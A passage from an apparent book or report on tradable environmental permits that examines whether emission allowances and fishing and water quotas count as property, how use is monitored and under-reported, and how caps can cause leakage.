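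| Permit | Use | Keep others from taking it | Sell | Keep against the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American sulfur dioxide allowance | One ton of emissions | Yes | Yes | No |
| American fishing quota | Share of a catch | Yes | Usually, within limits | No |
| Icelandic fishing quota | Share of a catch | Yes | Yes, within limits | Until parliament changes the law |
| New Zealand fishing quota | Share of a catch | Yes | Yes, within limits | Officials can cut the tonnage but generally not the share |
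| Australian water entitlement | Share of a water source | Yes | Yes | Depends on the reason for the cut |
| EU emission allowance | One tonne of emissions | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

### What legislators wrote

American law is the most explicit that a permit is a revocable permission. In section 403(f) of the Clean Air Act, Congress called a sulfur dioxide allowance a "limited authorization" that does "not constitute a property right", and it kept the power to limit or end it. In 2006 Congress added similar terms for fishing quotas to the fisheries law. Regulators may revoke, limit or modify a quota at any time without compensating the holder, and nobody owns a fish before catching it. The quotas last up to ten years but renew automatically unless regulators act.

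Under Iceland's 1990 fisheries law, the fish stocks are the common property of the nation, and a quota gives its holder neither ownership nor irrevocable control. The country's Supreme Court held in 2000 that quotas are permanent only in the sense that parliament must pass a law to change or abolish them. New Zealand gives quota holders stronger rights. Quota there lasts indefinitely, a public register records who owns it, and a bank can register a mortgage over it.

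Australian water entitlements can also be mortgaged. Australia's governments agreed in 2004 to divide the risk of a cut in water according to its cause. Holders bear the whole loss from drought or climate change, and governments bear the loss from a change in policy. If better science shows that a river can supply less, holders under water plans begun after 2014 bear the first 3 percentage points of the cut over ten years. The state bears a third of the next 3 points and the federal government two thirds, and the two governments split anything above 6 points equally.

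Suppose scientists conclude that a holder of 100 megalitres should get 10 less. The holder absorbs 3 megalitres, the state pays for 3 and the federal government pays for 4. If officials attribute the same cut to a drier climate, the holder absorbs all 10. A lower limit may well have both causes, so holders and governments could gain or lose a lot of money depending on how officials describe it.

The European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003) defines an allowance as an allowance to emit one tonne, valid only for meeting the directive's requirements and transferable under its rules. It leaves national law to determine whether an allowance is property. France, for example, classifies allowances as movable property.

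In *ArcelorMittal Rodange and Schifflange* (2017), the European Court of Justice considered whether Luxembourg could order ArcelorMittal to hand back 80,922 unused allowances without compensation. The company had stopped production at a steelworks without first telling the authorities, and had then received its usual free allocation. The court ruled that units issued in these circumstances were not allowances, so Luxembourg could take them back. It therefore did not have to decide what a holder of valid allowances owns.

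### How regulation made the air public

The legal scholar Daniel Cole thinks Congress was wrong, or at least too broad, in saying that an allowance is not a property right. His chapter in Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012) relies on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's view that one person has a right only if somebody else has a matching duty. Where nobody regulates pollution, a factory is free to emit, so nobody has a right to clean air.

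The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave factories a duty not to emit above legal limits. The public gained the matching right, which government agencies or any citizen could enforce in court. Cole concludes that regulation had turned an unowned resource into public property, although the Act does not mention ownership. Governments had already made airspace public property for aviation. In 1926 the United States claimed exclusive sovereignty over its airspace. In 1946, in a case brought by chicken farmers whose birds had died of fright under low-flying military aircraft, the Supreme Court held that landowners control the air immediately above their land and that the air higher up is a public highway.

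Under ordinary regulation, a power station was merely free to emit up to a limit that the government could change. In Cole's account, the allowances of 1990 turned a small part of the public's air into private rights that companies could hold, sell and defend in court. Ormet, an aluminium producer, claimed 89 per cent of the allowances issued to the power station that supplied it. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2000 and avoided the language of ownership, but it was still deciding which of two companies was entitled to the allowances.

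Cole treats an allowance as property against everyone except the government. From the legislative history, he infers that Congress wanted only to protect EPA from compensation claims if the agency later reduced the number of allowances. He also points out that the law recognises many kinds of incomplete ownership. For example, someone who owns a house for life may not ruin it for the next owner, and people in Britain own land even though they have no constitutional right to compensation if the state takes it.

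The economist Daniel Bromley and the fisheries scholar Seth Macinko argue that a fishing quota cannot be property because one fisherman cannot enforce the limit against another. Cole answers that they confuse the holder's right to catch fish up to the limit with the duty not to exceed it. The holder can defend the right against anyone who interferes, while the state enforces the duty because it is owed to the public.

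Cole's claim about private rights is more convincing than his claim about public property. A city that bans loud music at night gives the neighbours an enforceable right, but it would be odd to say that the city owns the silence. In reply to a related objection, Cole argues that sovereignty and ownership hardly differ in practice, because both are authority to decide how a resource is used. They do differ for carbon dioxide. The United States can keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace, but not foreign carbon dioxide. Each government controls only its own emitters, so none can set the total for the atmosphere they share.

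### Stolen allowances

An English case supports Cole's view that allowances are property between private parties. On 28 January 2010, an employee of Armstrong, a German flooring manufacturer, answered an email that appeared to come from the German emissions registry and gave away his account details. Within hours, according to Clifford Chance's *Armstrong v Winnington* (2012), the fraudster had moved 21,000 of Armstrong's EU allowances to Winnington, a British trading company. Winnington bought them for €267,645 from another company, Zen, which posed as their owner, and resold them almost immediately for a profit of €4,855.

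Winnington had no part in the fraud, so the court had to decide which of two victims should bear the loss. According to the High Court of Justice's *Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd* (2012), allowances exist only as numbered entries in electronic registries, with no document of title. The judge, Stephen Morris, nevertheless held that they were property. The Climate Litigation Database's *Armstrong DLW GmbH v. Winnington Networks Ltd* notes that he used a three-part test from *Re Celtic Extraction*, an earlier case about waste licences. For a permit to be property, a statute must entitle people who meet certain conditions to it, they must be able to transfer it, and it must have value.

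Winnington paid Zen even though Zen had not supplied all the identity documents Winnington asked for or confirmed that the allowances had come from its own account. Morris found that Winnington had either shut its eyes to the risk of theft or recklessly failed to make the checks an honest buyer would make. He gave judgment for Armstrong, so Winnington in effect had to pay for the allowances twice.

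Clifford Chance criticised the reasoning. Morris never decided what kind of intangible property an allowance was, and he did not discuss the old rule that a thief cannot pass on ownership. The theft also took place in a German account, so German law might have applied, though neither side seems to have argued this.

Under an EU regulation of 2011, a buyer who acts in good faith gets full title to an allowance even if the seller's title was defective. This makes trading quicker, because buyers do not have to trace an allowance's history. But a company in Armstrong's position could now permanently lose its allowances to a buyer who made proper checks, so the regulation weakens the holder's power to exclude others.

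### Ontario cancels its market

Unlike Armstrong, Koch Supply & Trading, an American company, had a dispute with a government. In May 2018 it bought allowances for about US$30.2 million at a joint auction held by Ontario, Québec and California, according to the Government of Canada's *NAFTA*. Ontario changed government in June, and the new government announced that it would end the scheme. California then stopped recognising Ontario's allowances, so Koch could not move its latest purchases there. In October, Ontario cancelled the allowances without compensating traders such as Koch.

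Koch sought its money back under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which protected foreign investors' property, including intangible property. In March 2024 three arbitrators unanimously dismissed the claim. IISD's *ICSID tribunal rules that emission trading allowances do not constitute “protected” investments* explains that NAFTA did not define property, so the arbitrators turned to Ontario law, but no court there had ruled on allowances.

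Canadian courts had reached different conclusions about whether comparable permits were property. The Supreme Court had counted a fishing licence as property when its holder went bankrupt. A federal appeals court later held that fishing licences and quotas were not property, mainly because the government had wide powers over them. Ontario's appeal court had accepted internet domain names as property but not tobacco-growing quotas.

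The arbitrators concluded from these cases that an owner must have exclusive control. They found that allowance holders lacked this control because Ontario had kept too much discretion over creating, allocating and cancelling allowances. They gave the Armstrong judgment limited weight because Morris had applied a different test. They also described it as "a very close case", according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Implications of Koch v. Canada for Emissions Trading Schemes* (2024).

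The reasoning is somewhat circular. The allowances were not property because the government could cancel them, and the government could cancel them without compensating the holders because they were not property. The best defence of the result is that bidders could read the law before they bid. If an allowance certain to be honoured would be worth $15 and bidders see a 10 per cent chance of cancellation, they should pay no more than $13.50. A refund would then compensate them for a risk that had already lowered the price.

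But that discount costs the public money at every auction. Ontario also abolished its cap rather than tightening it in response to new science, and a broad power to revoke permits made abolition cheaper.

### A cut in groundwater

Australia's High Court had already considered a cut meant to protect the resource. When New South Wales reduced its groundwater entitlements in the 2000s, ICM Agriculture and other farmers in the Lower Lachlan region lost well over half of theirs. The state's constitution did not guarantee compensation, so the farmers challenged the federal government's agreement to help fund the scheme, arguing that it led to an acquisition of their property without the "just terms" that the federal constitution requires.

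In 2009 six of the seven judges in *ICM Agriculture v Commonwealth* rejected the farmers' claim. They could do so without denying that the farmers' licences were property, because an acquisition requires somebody to gain something in the nature of property. Here the water stayed in the ground, and the state gained no new right because it had always had the power to limit pumping.

The constitution therefore did not require governments to make the payments they had offered these farmers. Australia still spent billions of dollars recovering water in the Murray-Darling Basin, largely because uncompensated cuts would have been so unpopular. The judgment might not protect a government that took one farmer's entitlement and gave it to another, since the second farmer would clearly gain something.

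### Free quota from a nation's fish

Two Icelandic fishermen complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that existing quota holders' rights were too strong. Erlingur Haraldsson and Örn Sveinsson had fished since their youth, but the free quota had gone to owners of boats that fished in the early 1980s. In 2001 they fished without quota to force a test case, and the courts fined them ISK 1 million each.

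In 2007 a majority of the Committee found that Iceland had violated their right to equal treatment. It accepted that allocating quota by past catches could be reasonable as a temporary measure. But the 1990 law had made the allocation permanent, and holders who no longer fished could sell or rent out their quota instead of returning it for someone else to use. In the majority's view, this had turned a right to use public property into private property.

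The Committee asked Iceland to compensate the men and review its system. The Committee's findings are not legally binding, and Iceland paid no compensation, though in 2009 it opened a summer coastal fishery to small boats without quota. The case shows that declaring national ownership achieves little if the first recipients get a lasting, tradable right for free. Later entrants have to pay more for that right when it is more secure.

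### Carbon credits

The legal position of offset credits, which are issued for reductions outside a cap, is even less settled. Many come from private organisations, so there may be no statute defining what a buyer receives. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body in Rome that drafts model rules of private law, is writing principles on their legal nature. In May 2026 its secretariat submitted a draft to the Governing Council and asked for permission to begin open consultations (UNIDROIT, 2026).

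UNIDROIT's *Summary Report of the Ninth Session* (2026) lists revocation and over-issuance among the topics still under discussion on 16 June. Suppose a company buys 1,000 credits and an auditor later finds that the project earned only 600. If the registry revokes 400, the company loses them even if it bought them in good faith. If the registry leaves them valid, the company can claim 400 tonnes of reductions that never happened. Making the issuer buy and cancel 400 credits backed by real reductions avoids both problems, provided the issuer can still afford it.

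It can also be hard to determine which country's law should apply. A credit may come from a forest in one country, appear in a registry in a second and belong to a company in a third. Experts at the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) agreed a position on the draft principle on this question in December 2025, according to HCCH's *Carbon Markets*.

### How secure does a permit need to be?

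Economists usually favour secure permits because holders will then invest for the long term. Suppose a permit earns *a* a year indefinitely, the interest rate is *r*, and the state cancels the permit each year with probability *q*. If payments come at the end of each year and stop on cancellation, its value is

*V* = *a*(1 − *q*)/(*r* + *q*).

A permit that earns €100 a year and can never be cancelled is worth €2,000 when interest is 5 per cent. A 5 per cent yearly risk of cancellation reduces its value to €950. A bank will lend less against such a permit, and its holder will hesitate to build a plant that needs twenty years of permits to pay for itself.

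Support for conservation survives much more insecurity. In the earlier fishing example, a quota holder gave up 20 tonnes a year for three years and then gained 20 tonnes a year. If fish prices stay the same, the sacrifice is worthwhile as long as

((1 − *q*)/(1 + *r*))³ > 1/2.

With interest at 5 per cent, the holder has good reason to accept the cut until the yearly risk of losing the quota reaches about one in six. A risk of 5 per cent more than halves the permit's value but still leaves that reason in place. The result depends on the stock recovering fairly quickly. For a slow-growing fish such as orange roughy, the holder would need far more security.

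Holders with secure rights may also use those rights to resist cuts. If a stock needs 30 years to recover, an owner who plans to retire in five could lose money from a lower limit, unless buyers expect the recovery and pay more for the quota. If permits are revocable, the government can act on new science despite holders' objections and without compensating them.

Even permits with little legal protection can be hard to adjust. Congress could have reduced the sulfur dioxide allowances without compensation, but it had not given EPA the power to do so, and the price collapsed after EPA tried to tighten the cap by other means. A cap is easier to update as the science changes if an authority has clear power to change it and holders know the rules when they buy.

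### Secure shares of a changing total

Percentage shares let the law give holders security without fixing the total catch. In the earlier example, a lower catch limit reduced a boat owner's catch from 10 tonnes to 6. An owner with a right to 10 tonnes could argue for compensation because the state has taken part of that right, while an owner with a right to 1 per cent of the limit still has all of it.

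The owner loses the same 4 tonnes in both cases, so they still have a reason to fight the cut. In New Zealand, owners of snapper quota went to court over a lower catch limit in the 1990s. The Court of Appeal accepted in 1997 that quota is valuable property, but held that it is subject to the law under which the minister sets the limit. After such a ruling, holders can still challenge how the minister chose the limit, for example by arguing that officials ignored evidence, but they can't demand payment just because the limit fell.

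Emission schemes can get a similar result by issuing permits only a short time ahead. The EU auctions allowances year by year, so when it lowers a future cap, it mostly cuts allowances it has not yet issued. The sulfur dioxide programme sold some allowances seven years before anyone could use them, which gave companies more certainty but left more holders with something to lose when the rules changed.

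Percentage shares do not help a government that wants to change who holds them. If Iceland took a tenth of all quota from its holders and gave it to new fishermen, each holder's share would shrink even if the total catch stayed the same. A law could avoid a sudden loss by making shares expire gradually. If 5 per cent of every share returned to the state each year for auction, a holder who bought nothing would have about 60 per cent of the original share after ten years. Buyers would know in advance that their shares would shrink and would pay less for them, while new entrants could bid for quota at auction instead of buying it from the first recipients.

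## How is use measured, and what happens where it is not?

A permit doesn't limit use if the authority can't tell how much the holder has used, however clearly the law defines it. An irrigator with an allocation of 100 megalitres and no meter can pump 150, and the excess won't appear in the official records. Trade makes this worse, because the irrigator can also sell the 100 megalitres to a neighbour and keep pumping as much as before. The neighbour then legally uses the purchased allocation, and the river loses another 100 megalitres.

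Use is cheapest to measure where a few large users do most of the damage. Dolšak (2011), in *Rights to Pollute*, notes that a large, dispersed resource is costly to monitor and that having few permit holders makes monitoring easier. This is one reason carbon markets usually start with power stations. But her chapter in Cole and Ostrom points out that in some places most greenhouse gases come from deforestation, waste or transport.

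### When does under-reporting pay?

If a firm caught hiding a tonne must buy a permit at price *P* and pay a fine *F*, the earlier deterrence formula makes honest reporting cheaper when the probability of detection *d* satisfies

*d* > *P*/(*P* + *F*).

With allowances at €80 a tonne and the EU's basic fine at €100 a tonne, inspectors would have to find 44 per cent of hidden emissions to make hiding them unprofitable. With a fine of €1,000, finding 8 per cent would be enough. The basic fine was meant for companies that openly fall short of allowances, and national penalties for false reports are added to it.

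When inspectors are corrupt, a larger fine increases the bribe a firm is willing to pay. An inspector who finds 1,000 hidden tonnes can cost the firm €180,000 under the first fine and €1,080,000 under the second, so the firm gains by paying any smaller sum for the inspector's silence.

### Chimneys, fuel and fish

In American power stations, one instrument in the smokestack measures the concentration of sulfur dioxide, *C*, in parts per million. Another measures the flow of gas, *Q*, in cubic feet per hour. Software calculates the pounds emitted each hour as 1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × *C* × *Q*. At 500 parts per million and 60 million cubic feet an hour, a unit emits 4,980 pounds, or about 2.5 tons. Operators check the instruments daily against a gas of known concentration.

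An operator could still switch the monitor off when emissions are high. The federal rule in eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* discourages this by filling gaps with figures that rise as the monitor becomes less reliable. Suppose the unit above loses its concentration readings for 100 hours, during which it really emits 249 tons:

| Share of hours with valid readings | Figure that fills the gap | Example, parts per million | Tons charged |
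|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 600 | 299 |
| 90% to 95% | 95th percentile of those hours | 650 | 324 |
| 80% to 90% | Highest of those hours | 800 | 398 |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the unit could produce | 2,000 | 996 |

The rule is less strict for short gaps. If the monitor has worked at least 95 per cent of the time, the operator fills a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the readings from the hours just before and after it. An operator whose scrubber and monitor both fail for 20 hours could therefore surrender too few allowances to cover the unit's emissions. An operator who tried this often would lower the monitor's availability and have to surrender more allowances for later gaps.

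Most European plants calculate their carbon dioxide instead:

emissions = fuel burned × energy content × emission factor × share of carbon oxidised.

A plant that burns 10,000 tonnes of coal containing 25 gigajoules of energy per tonne uses 250,000 gigajoules. If each gigajoule releases 0.095 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 99 per cent of the carbon burns, the plant emits about 23,500 tonnes. The operator first agrees a monitoring plan with the authority, then weighs the fuel and sends samples to a laboratory. An accredited verifier compares the resulting report with invoices, meters and stocks. If no verified report arrives on time, the authority estimates the emissions cautiously.

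Fuel invoices are useful evidence because the supplier keeps a copy and has no reason to understate its sales. Calculating emissions from fuel purchases works for carbon dioxide because nearly all the carbon in the fuel leaves through the chimney. It would work badly for soot, since the amount that escapes depends on whether the filters are running.

Fisheries rely on a similar double record. In New Zealand, the skipper reports the catch, a licensed buyer weighs and reports what comes ashore, and officials compare the two. Neither record reveals fish that the crew threw overboard. Observers can see this happen, but they travel on only some trips, and skippers may behave better with an observer aboard.

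Cameras can cover every trip, though watching all the footage is expensive. In British Columbia's hook-and-line fishery for bottom-dwelling fish, reviewers watch a random tenth and compare it with the skipper's log. If the two disagree too much, the skipper may have to pay for a full review. If a skipper dumps fish on 20 hauls, there is an 88 per cent chance that reviewers will watch at least one of them.

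### Who pays the auditor?

European companies choose and pay their own verifiers, so a strict verifier may lose clients. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for this conflict of interest in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many factories there had to submit yearly pollution audits and hired the auditors themselves. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the required samples.

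The researchers and the state regulator randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

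Repeat visits to plants under the old rules showed that the audits often understated pollution. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants were above the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, while the repeat readings showed 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings.

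The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent across all the pollutants measured. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest people. The researchers changed several things together, so they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the pay change mattered.

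Plants under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so a plant slightly above them risked little if its auditor reported honestly.

### A market for soot in Surat

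Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, tested a cap-and-trade market for particle emissions in the Gujarati city of Surat. The regulator required 318 large plants, mostly coal-burning textile factories, to install continuous monitors. The experiment randomly assigned 162 of them to the market and left the other 156 under the old limits on concentration.

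Each permit covered one kilogram and expired after four to six weeks. The regulator gave away 80 per cent of the permits in proportion to the capacity of each plant's boilers and heaters, and auctioned the rest. It first set the cap at 280 tonnes a month by assuming that every plant ran constantly at the legal limit. When the monitors showed that this was far too loose, the regulator lowered the cap in steps to 170 tonnes.

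Permits sold for 5 to 16 rupees, and the fine was 200 rupees for every kilogram emitted without one. At a price of 11 rupees, the fine deters a plant that expects officials to catch about one overrun in 18. Officials could collect the fine easily because plants had already paid a deposit, usually 200,000 rupees. In the first period, one plant exceeded its permits by 3,260 kilograms and paid a fine of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

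Plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99 per cent of the time. Before the experiment, only 66 per cent of them had met the concentration limits. Some plants were still closed after the Covid lockdown, and the regulator replaced their missing readings with high estimates, then gave them extra permits. Without those permits, the 99 per cent figure falls to 97 per cent.

Emissions were 20 to 30 per cent lower than in the comparison group, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. The market combined trading with a tighter cap and stricter enforcement, so trading alone can't explain the reduction. To isolate the effect of trading on costs, the researchers used the plants' 8,433 bids to estimate what each plant would pay to cut another kilogram of emissions. They found that the market lowered the running costs of pollution control by 11 per cent for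 the same total emissions.

An earlier randomised trial had found that installing monitors alone did not reduce emissions. Under the old system, officials could use the readings to decide where to send an inspector but not to impose a penalty. The comparison plants also had monitors but polluted more than the plants in the market.

Monitoring costs about $5,000 a year per plant, but the researchers estimate that a market that cut emissions by 30 per cent would save each plant only about $650 in running costs. The market is therefore worthwhile mainly because cleaner air saves lives, and they estimate its health benefits at 25 or more times its costs. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat has begun a second market in Ahmedabad and that Maharashtra is preparing one for sulfur dioxide.

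### Forged coal samples in China

Punitive estimates for missing data can tempt companies to invent the data. In the early years of China's carbon market, a power station that did not test the carbon in its coal had to assume 33.56 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule, although ordinary coal contains about 26. For a plant that emitted a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, this added about 290,000 tonnes to its reported emissions. At 50 yuan per tonne, the extra emissions were worth 14.5 million yuan, far more than the cost of a laboratory report.

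In March 2022, China's environment ministry publicly accused four consulting and testing firms of helping companies falsify their data, for example by making up coal samples and changing the dates on test reports. The government later lowered the default figure and made plants submit data monthly. Regulations that took effect in 2024 let the government confiscate a company's illegal gain and add a fine of five to ten times that amount. By the formula above, the lower fine deters falsification only if officials catch more than one case in six.

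### Fish that never reach the dock

In 2016, Glenn Simmons and colleagues estimated the total catch in New Zealand waters between 1950 and 2010. They combined official statistics with earlier investigations and confidential interviews with people in the industry. Their estimate was 2.7 times the reported catch for the whole period, and about twice the reported catch for the years after quotas began in 1986. Most of the difference was commercial catch that crews landed without reporting or threw back dead.

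The government rejected the figures, arguing that the researchers had extended anecdotes to whole fleets and decades, and that much of the period came before the quota system. This is a fair criticism of the precise totals, but the government had its own evidence of dumping. In 2012 and 2013, cameras on a few boats off the South Island recorded crews illegally discarding fish, and officials did not prosecute. An independent review in 2016 found the handling of those cases flawed.

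If a fleet always catches twice what it reports, scientists will underestimate both the catch and the stock, so a catch limit based on their figures may still be roughly sustainable. The danger is greater when the unreported share changes. For example, if crews start dumping more fish, the stock can decline while reported catches stay within the limit.

New Zealand later put cameras on much of its inshore fleet. Official figures from 2024 for 127 boats show that after the cameras were installed, skippers' reported discards of fish rose by 46 per cent, their reported encounters with albatrosses more than tripled, and their reported dolphin captures rose almost sevenfold. Most of the increase presumably came from more honest reporting, since the boats had probably not become so much more dangerous to dolphins.

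### Unmetered water

In July 2017, an Australian television programme alleged that some cotton growers on the Barwon-Darling, in the northern Murray-Darling Basin, had pumped water illegally and tampered with meters. Part of the water was supposed to stay in the river for the environment. A review led by Ken Matthews, a former senior federal official, found that New South Wales had enforced its water laws poorly. A separate review by the Basin authority found that meters covered only a quarter to a half of the surface water taken in the northern Basin.

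The state set up an independent regulator in 2018 and began to require better meters, starting with the largest pumps. In 2019 a court fined one Barwon-Darling irrigator about A$190,000 for offences that included pumping during a ban. Meters on pumps still do not measure floodwater that flows across a farm into a private reservoir. To measure this water, officials need a gauge in the reservoir and a survey of its shape, so that they can convert a change in depth into a volume.

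Satellite images provide a rough check on water meters. If they show a farm irrigating 1,000 hectares of cotton, and the crop needs about 8 megalitres per hectare, the farm probably used about 8,000 megalitres. If its meters show 5,000, an inspector has a reason to visit, though rain or stored water could explain the gap.

### What satellites can see

Large fishing boats often broadcast their positions by radio, but a crew can switch the transmitter off. Fernando Paolo, David Kroodsma and colleagues compared these broadcasts with satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021 and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking data. Many of these boats were fishing legally, since some countries do not require public broadcasts and some governments track boats privately. Radar can locate a boat but cannot measure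 its catch.

Scientists detected illegal CFC-11 by measuring the air, and satellites can now measure carbon dioxide from individual power stations in a similar way. Ray Nassar and colleagues showed in 2022 that estimates from two NASA instruments tracked the rise and fall in emissions from Bełchatów, a giant coal-fired station in Poland. The basic calculation multiplies the extra carbon dioxide in each metre of the plume's length by the wind speed. If each metre holds 200 extra kilograms and the wind blows at 5 metres a second, the station emits a tonne a second, or about 31.5 million tonnes a year at that rate.

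These instruments measure a given power station only occasionally and cannot measure through cloud. The EU plans to launch its CO2M satellites from 2027, which will cover far more of the Earth's surface. MethaneSAT, which measured methane leaks from oil and gas fields, failed in June 2025 after little more than a year in orbit. Even with frequent images, errors in the wind speed cause errors in the emissions estimate. If the true speed in the example is 4 metres a second instead of 5, the estimate is 25 per cent too high. That error is too large for deciding how many allowances the station owes, but the estimate would still expose an operator who reported half the real emissions.

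## Does the damage move outside the cap?

A factory can report every tonne honestly and stay within its permits while the cap pushes emissions somewhere else. Economists call this leakage. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, quote the definition of the UN's climate panel:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the cap ÷ fall in emissions inside it.

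If a cap cuts emissions by 100 tonnes among the sources it covers but raises them by 30 tonnes elsewhere, the leakage rate is 30 per cent and global emissions fall by 70 tonnes. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if production moves to dirtier plants. It can also be negative, for example if companies respond to the cap by developing cleaner equipment and then install it in every country.

Both numbers are differences from what would have happened without the cap, so even perfect meters can't measure leakage directly, and researchers have to estimate it.

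### How use escapes a cap

Governments worry most about production moving abroad. If permits make European steel more expensive, customers may buy steel from a country without a cap instead, which would move emissions and jobs there.

A cap can also shift emissions elsewhere without any factory moving, because it can make fuel cheaper for buyers outside the cap. Suppose users under a cap buy 100 fewer units of coal. The price falls until the extra coal bought by others and the cut in mine output add up to 100 units. If each €1 fall in price leads other buyers to take *b* more units and mines to produce *s* fewer, the leakage rate is *b*/(*b* + *s*). With *b* at 2 and *s* at 8, the price falls by €10, other buyers burn 20 more units, and leakage is 20 per cent.

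Sometimes only the contracts change. A buyer under the cap switches from a dirty supplier to a clean one, and the clean supplier's former customers switch to the dirty one. The buyer's reported emissions fall, but every plant runs as before.

Finally, users may turn to a substitute that the cap doesn't cover, such as groundwater instead of river water.

### Has European industry moved?

Multinational companies should be the quickest to shift production, because they already own plants abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues followed 1,122 of them from 2007 to 2014, including 261 with plants in the EU Emissions Trading System. If the system had driven production abroad, Europe's share of those 261 companies' emissions would have fallen relative to its share of the other companies' emissions. They found no such fall, even in the industries that the Commission considers most at risk, and ruled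 out a leakage rate above 14 per cent. The regulated companies also seem to have cut emissions outside Europe.

This method misses European companies' loss of customers to foreign rivals, but studies of trade can detect it. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, examined the value of traded goods and the carbon emitted in making them, and found no evidence of leakage. But Wang and Kuusi, in *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, concluded from newer data that some had occurred. Studies of foreign investment also find some movement. In Germany, it was concentrated in a few companies that had relatively little invested in heavy equipment and so could presumably move most easily.

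Economic models had often predicted more leakage. Estimates for the Kyoto Protocol ran as high as 100 per cent, although some were negative. In 2012 Christoph Böhringer, Edward Balistreri and Thomas Rutherford compared twelve models of a climate policy adopted by most rich countries and no others. The models' estimates of leakage ranged from 5 to 19 per cent and averaged 12.

One reason for the difference is that the models include the effect of cheaper fuel, which the later studies mostly can't detect. A fall in the world price of coal affects regulated and unregulated companies alike, so it doesn't show up when researchers compare the two. Many models also assumed higher carbon prices than companies faced, and made it too easy to move production. In the multinational study, an allowance cost only about €10 on average, which gave companies little reason to move a plant such as a steelworks.

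Free allowances complicate the comparison further. In the earlier steel example, they cut the dirtier mill's carbon cost from €120 to €30 per tonne of steel. If moving abroad would cost €50 per tonne, the mill stays. A researcher who sees only that the mill stayed can't tell whether it would also have stayed at the full €120. The EU gives more free allowances to sectors at greater risk of leakage (Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis, 2024, *A positive trade-off*), so the companies most likely to leave also get the most help to stay.

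The evidence therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that allowances caused little industrial leakage when they were cheap and many were free. World Commerce Review's *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* argues that tighter EU policy could quickly change those conditions. The allowance price is already more than seven times the average in the multinational study.

### Electricity moves more easily than steel

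The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative has capped emissions from power stations in a group of north-eastern American states since 2009. Some of these states share a grid with uncapped states such as Pennsylvania, so a power station in an uncapped state can replace one under the cap within minutes.

The economists Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff estimated in 2018 that higher emissions in neighbouring states offset about half of the reduction in the capped states, even though permits cost only a few dollars a ton in the scheme's early years. Total emissions still fell, because much of the electricity generation lost in the capped states came from coal and much of the replacement came from efficient gas-fired stations.

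California tried to keep emissions from moving outside its cap by making companies that import electricity surrender permits for it. If an importer can't identify the power station, the state assumes emissions of 0.428 tonnes per megawatt-hour, while a coal-fired station emits about 1 tonne. Suppose a utility ends a contract for a million megawatt-hours of coal power and buys unspecified power instead. Its reported emissions fall from 1 million tonnes to 428,000, but total emissions do not fall if the coal station sells the same electricity to Arizona.

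In 2013 Southern California Edison sold its share of two coal-fired units at Four Corners, in New Mexico, to an Arizona utility that kept them running. The carbon market was not solely responsible, since an earlier California law against long-term investment in coal power was a major reason for the sale. California bans such swaps, which regulators call "resource shuffling", but exempts many ordinary transactions. Without these exemptions, officials would have to decide whether a utility changed suppliers for a legitimate reason.

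### Boats and wells

If owners under individual quotas sell their spare boats instead of scrapping them, the buyers may use them in a fishery without quotas. For this reason, when Congress divided the Bering Sea pollock catch among a limited group of vessels in 1998, it also limited how much those vessels could catch in other fisheries.

Such limits have a reasonable basis. A 2016 study by Stephanie Cunningham, Lori Bennear and Martin Smith found evidence that a quota programme for New England's bottom-dwelling fish increased catches in neighbouring fisheries. A leakage rate in tonnes is less informative for fish than for carbon dioxide, because 30 extra tonnes of catch may do no harm to an abundant species but could be disastrous for a depleted one.

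Australia's Murray-Darling cap of the 1990s covered river water but not groundwater, and irrigators pumped more from wells. The two sources are often connected, and CSIRO found in 2008 that about a quarter of the groundwater in use would eventually come from rivers. Suppose irrigators take 100 units less from a river and pump 30 more from wells. At that ratio, the river eventually loses 7.5 of the 100 units it gained, and the other 22.5 come mainly from the groundwater itself. The Basin Plan of 2012 limited groundwater as well, though it set many of the limits above existing use.

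### Three remedies

Suppose a European mill can make a tonne of steel for €620 before carbon costs, and a foreign mill can deliver one to Europe for €670. Each emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and an allowance costs €80.

| Policy | European steel | Imported steel |
|---|---|---|
| No carbon price | €620 | €670 |
| Cap in Europe only | €780 | €670 |
| The same, with 1.5 free allowances per tonne of steel | €660 | €670 |
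| Both mills under a cap with the same price | €780 | €830 |
| Cap in Europe, with a charge on imports | €780 | €830 |

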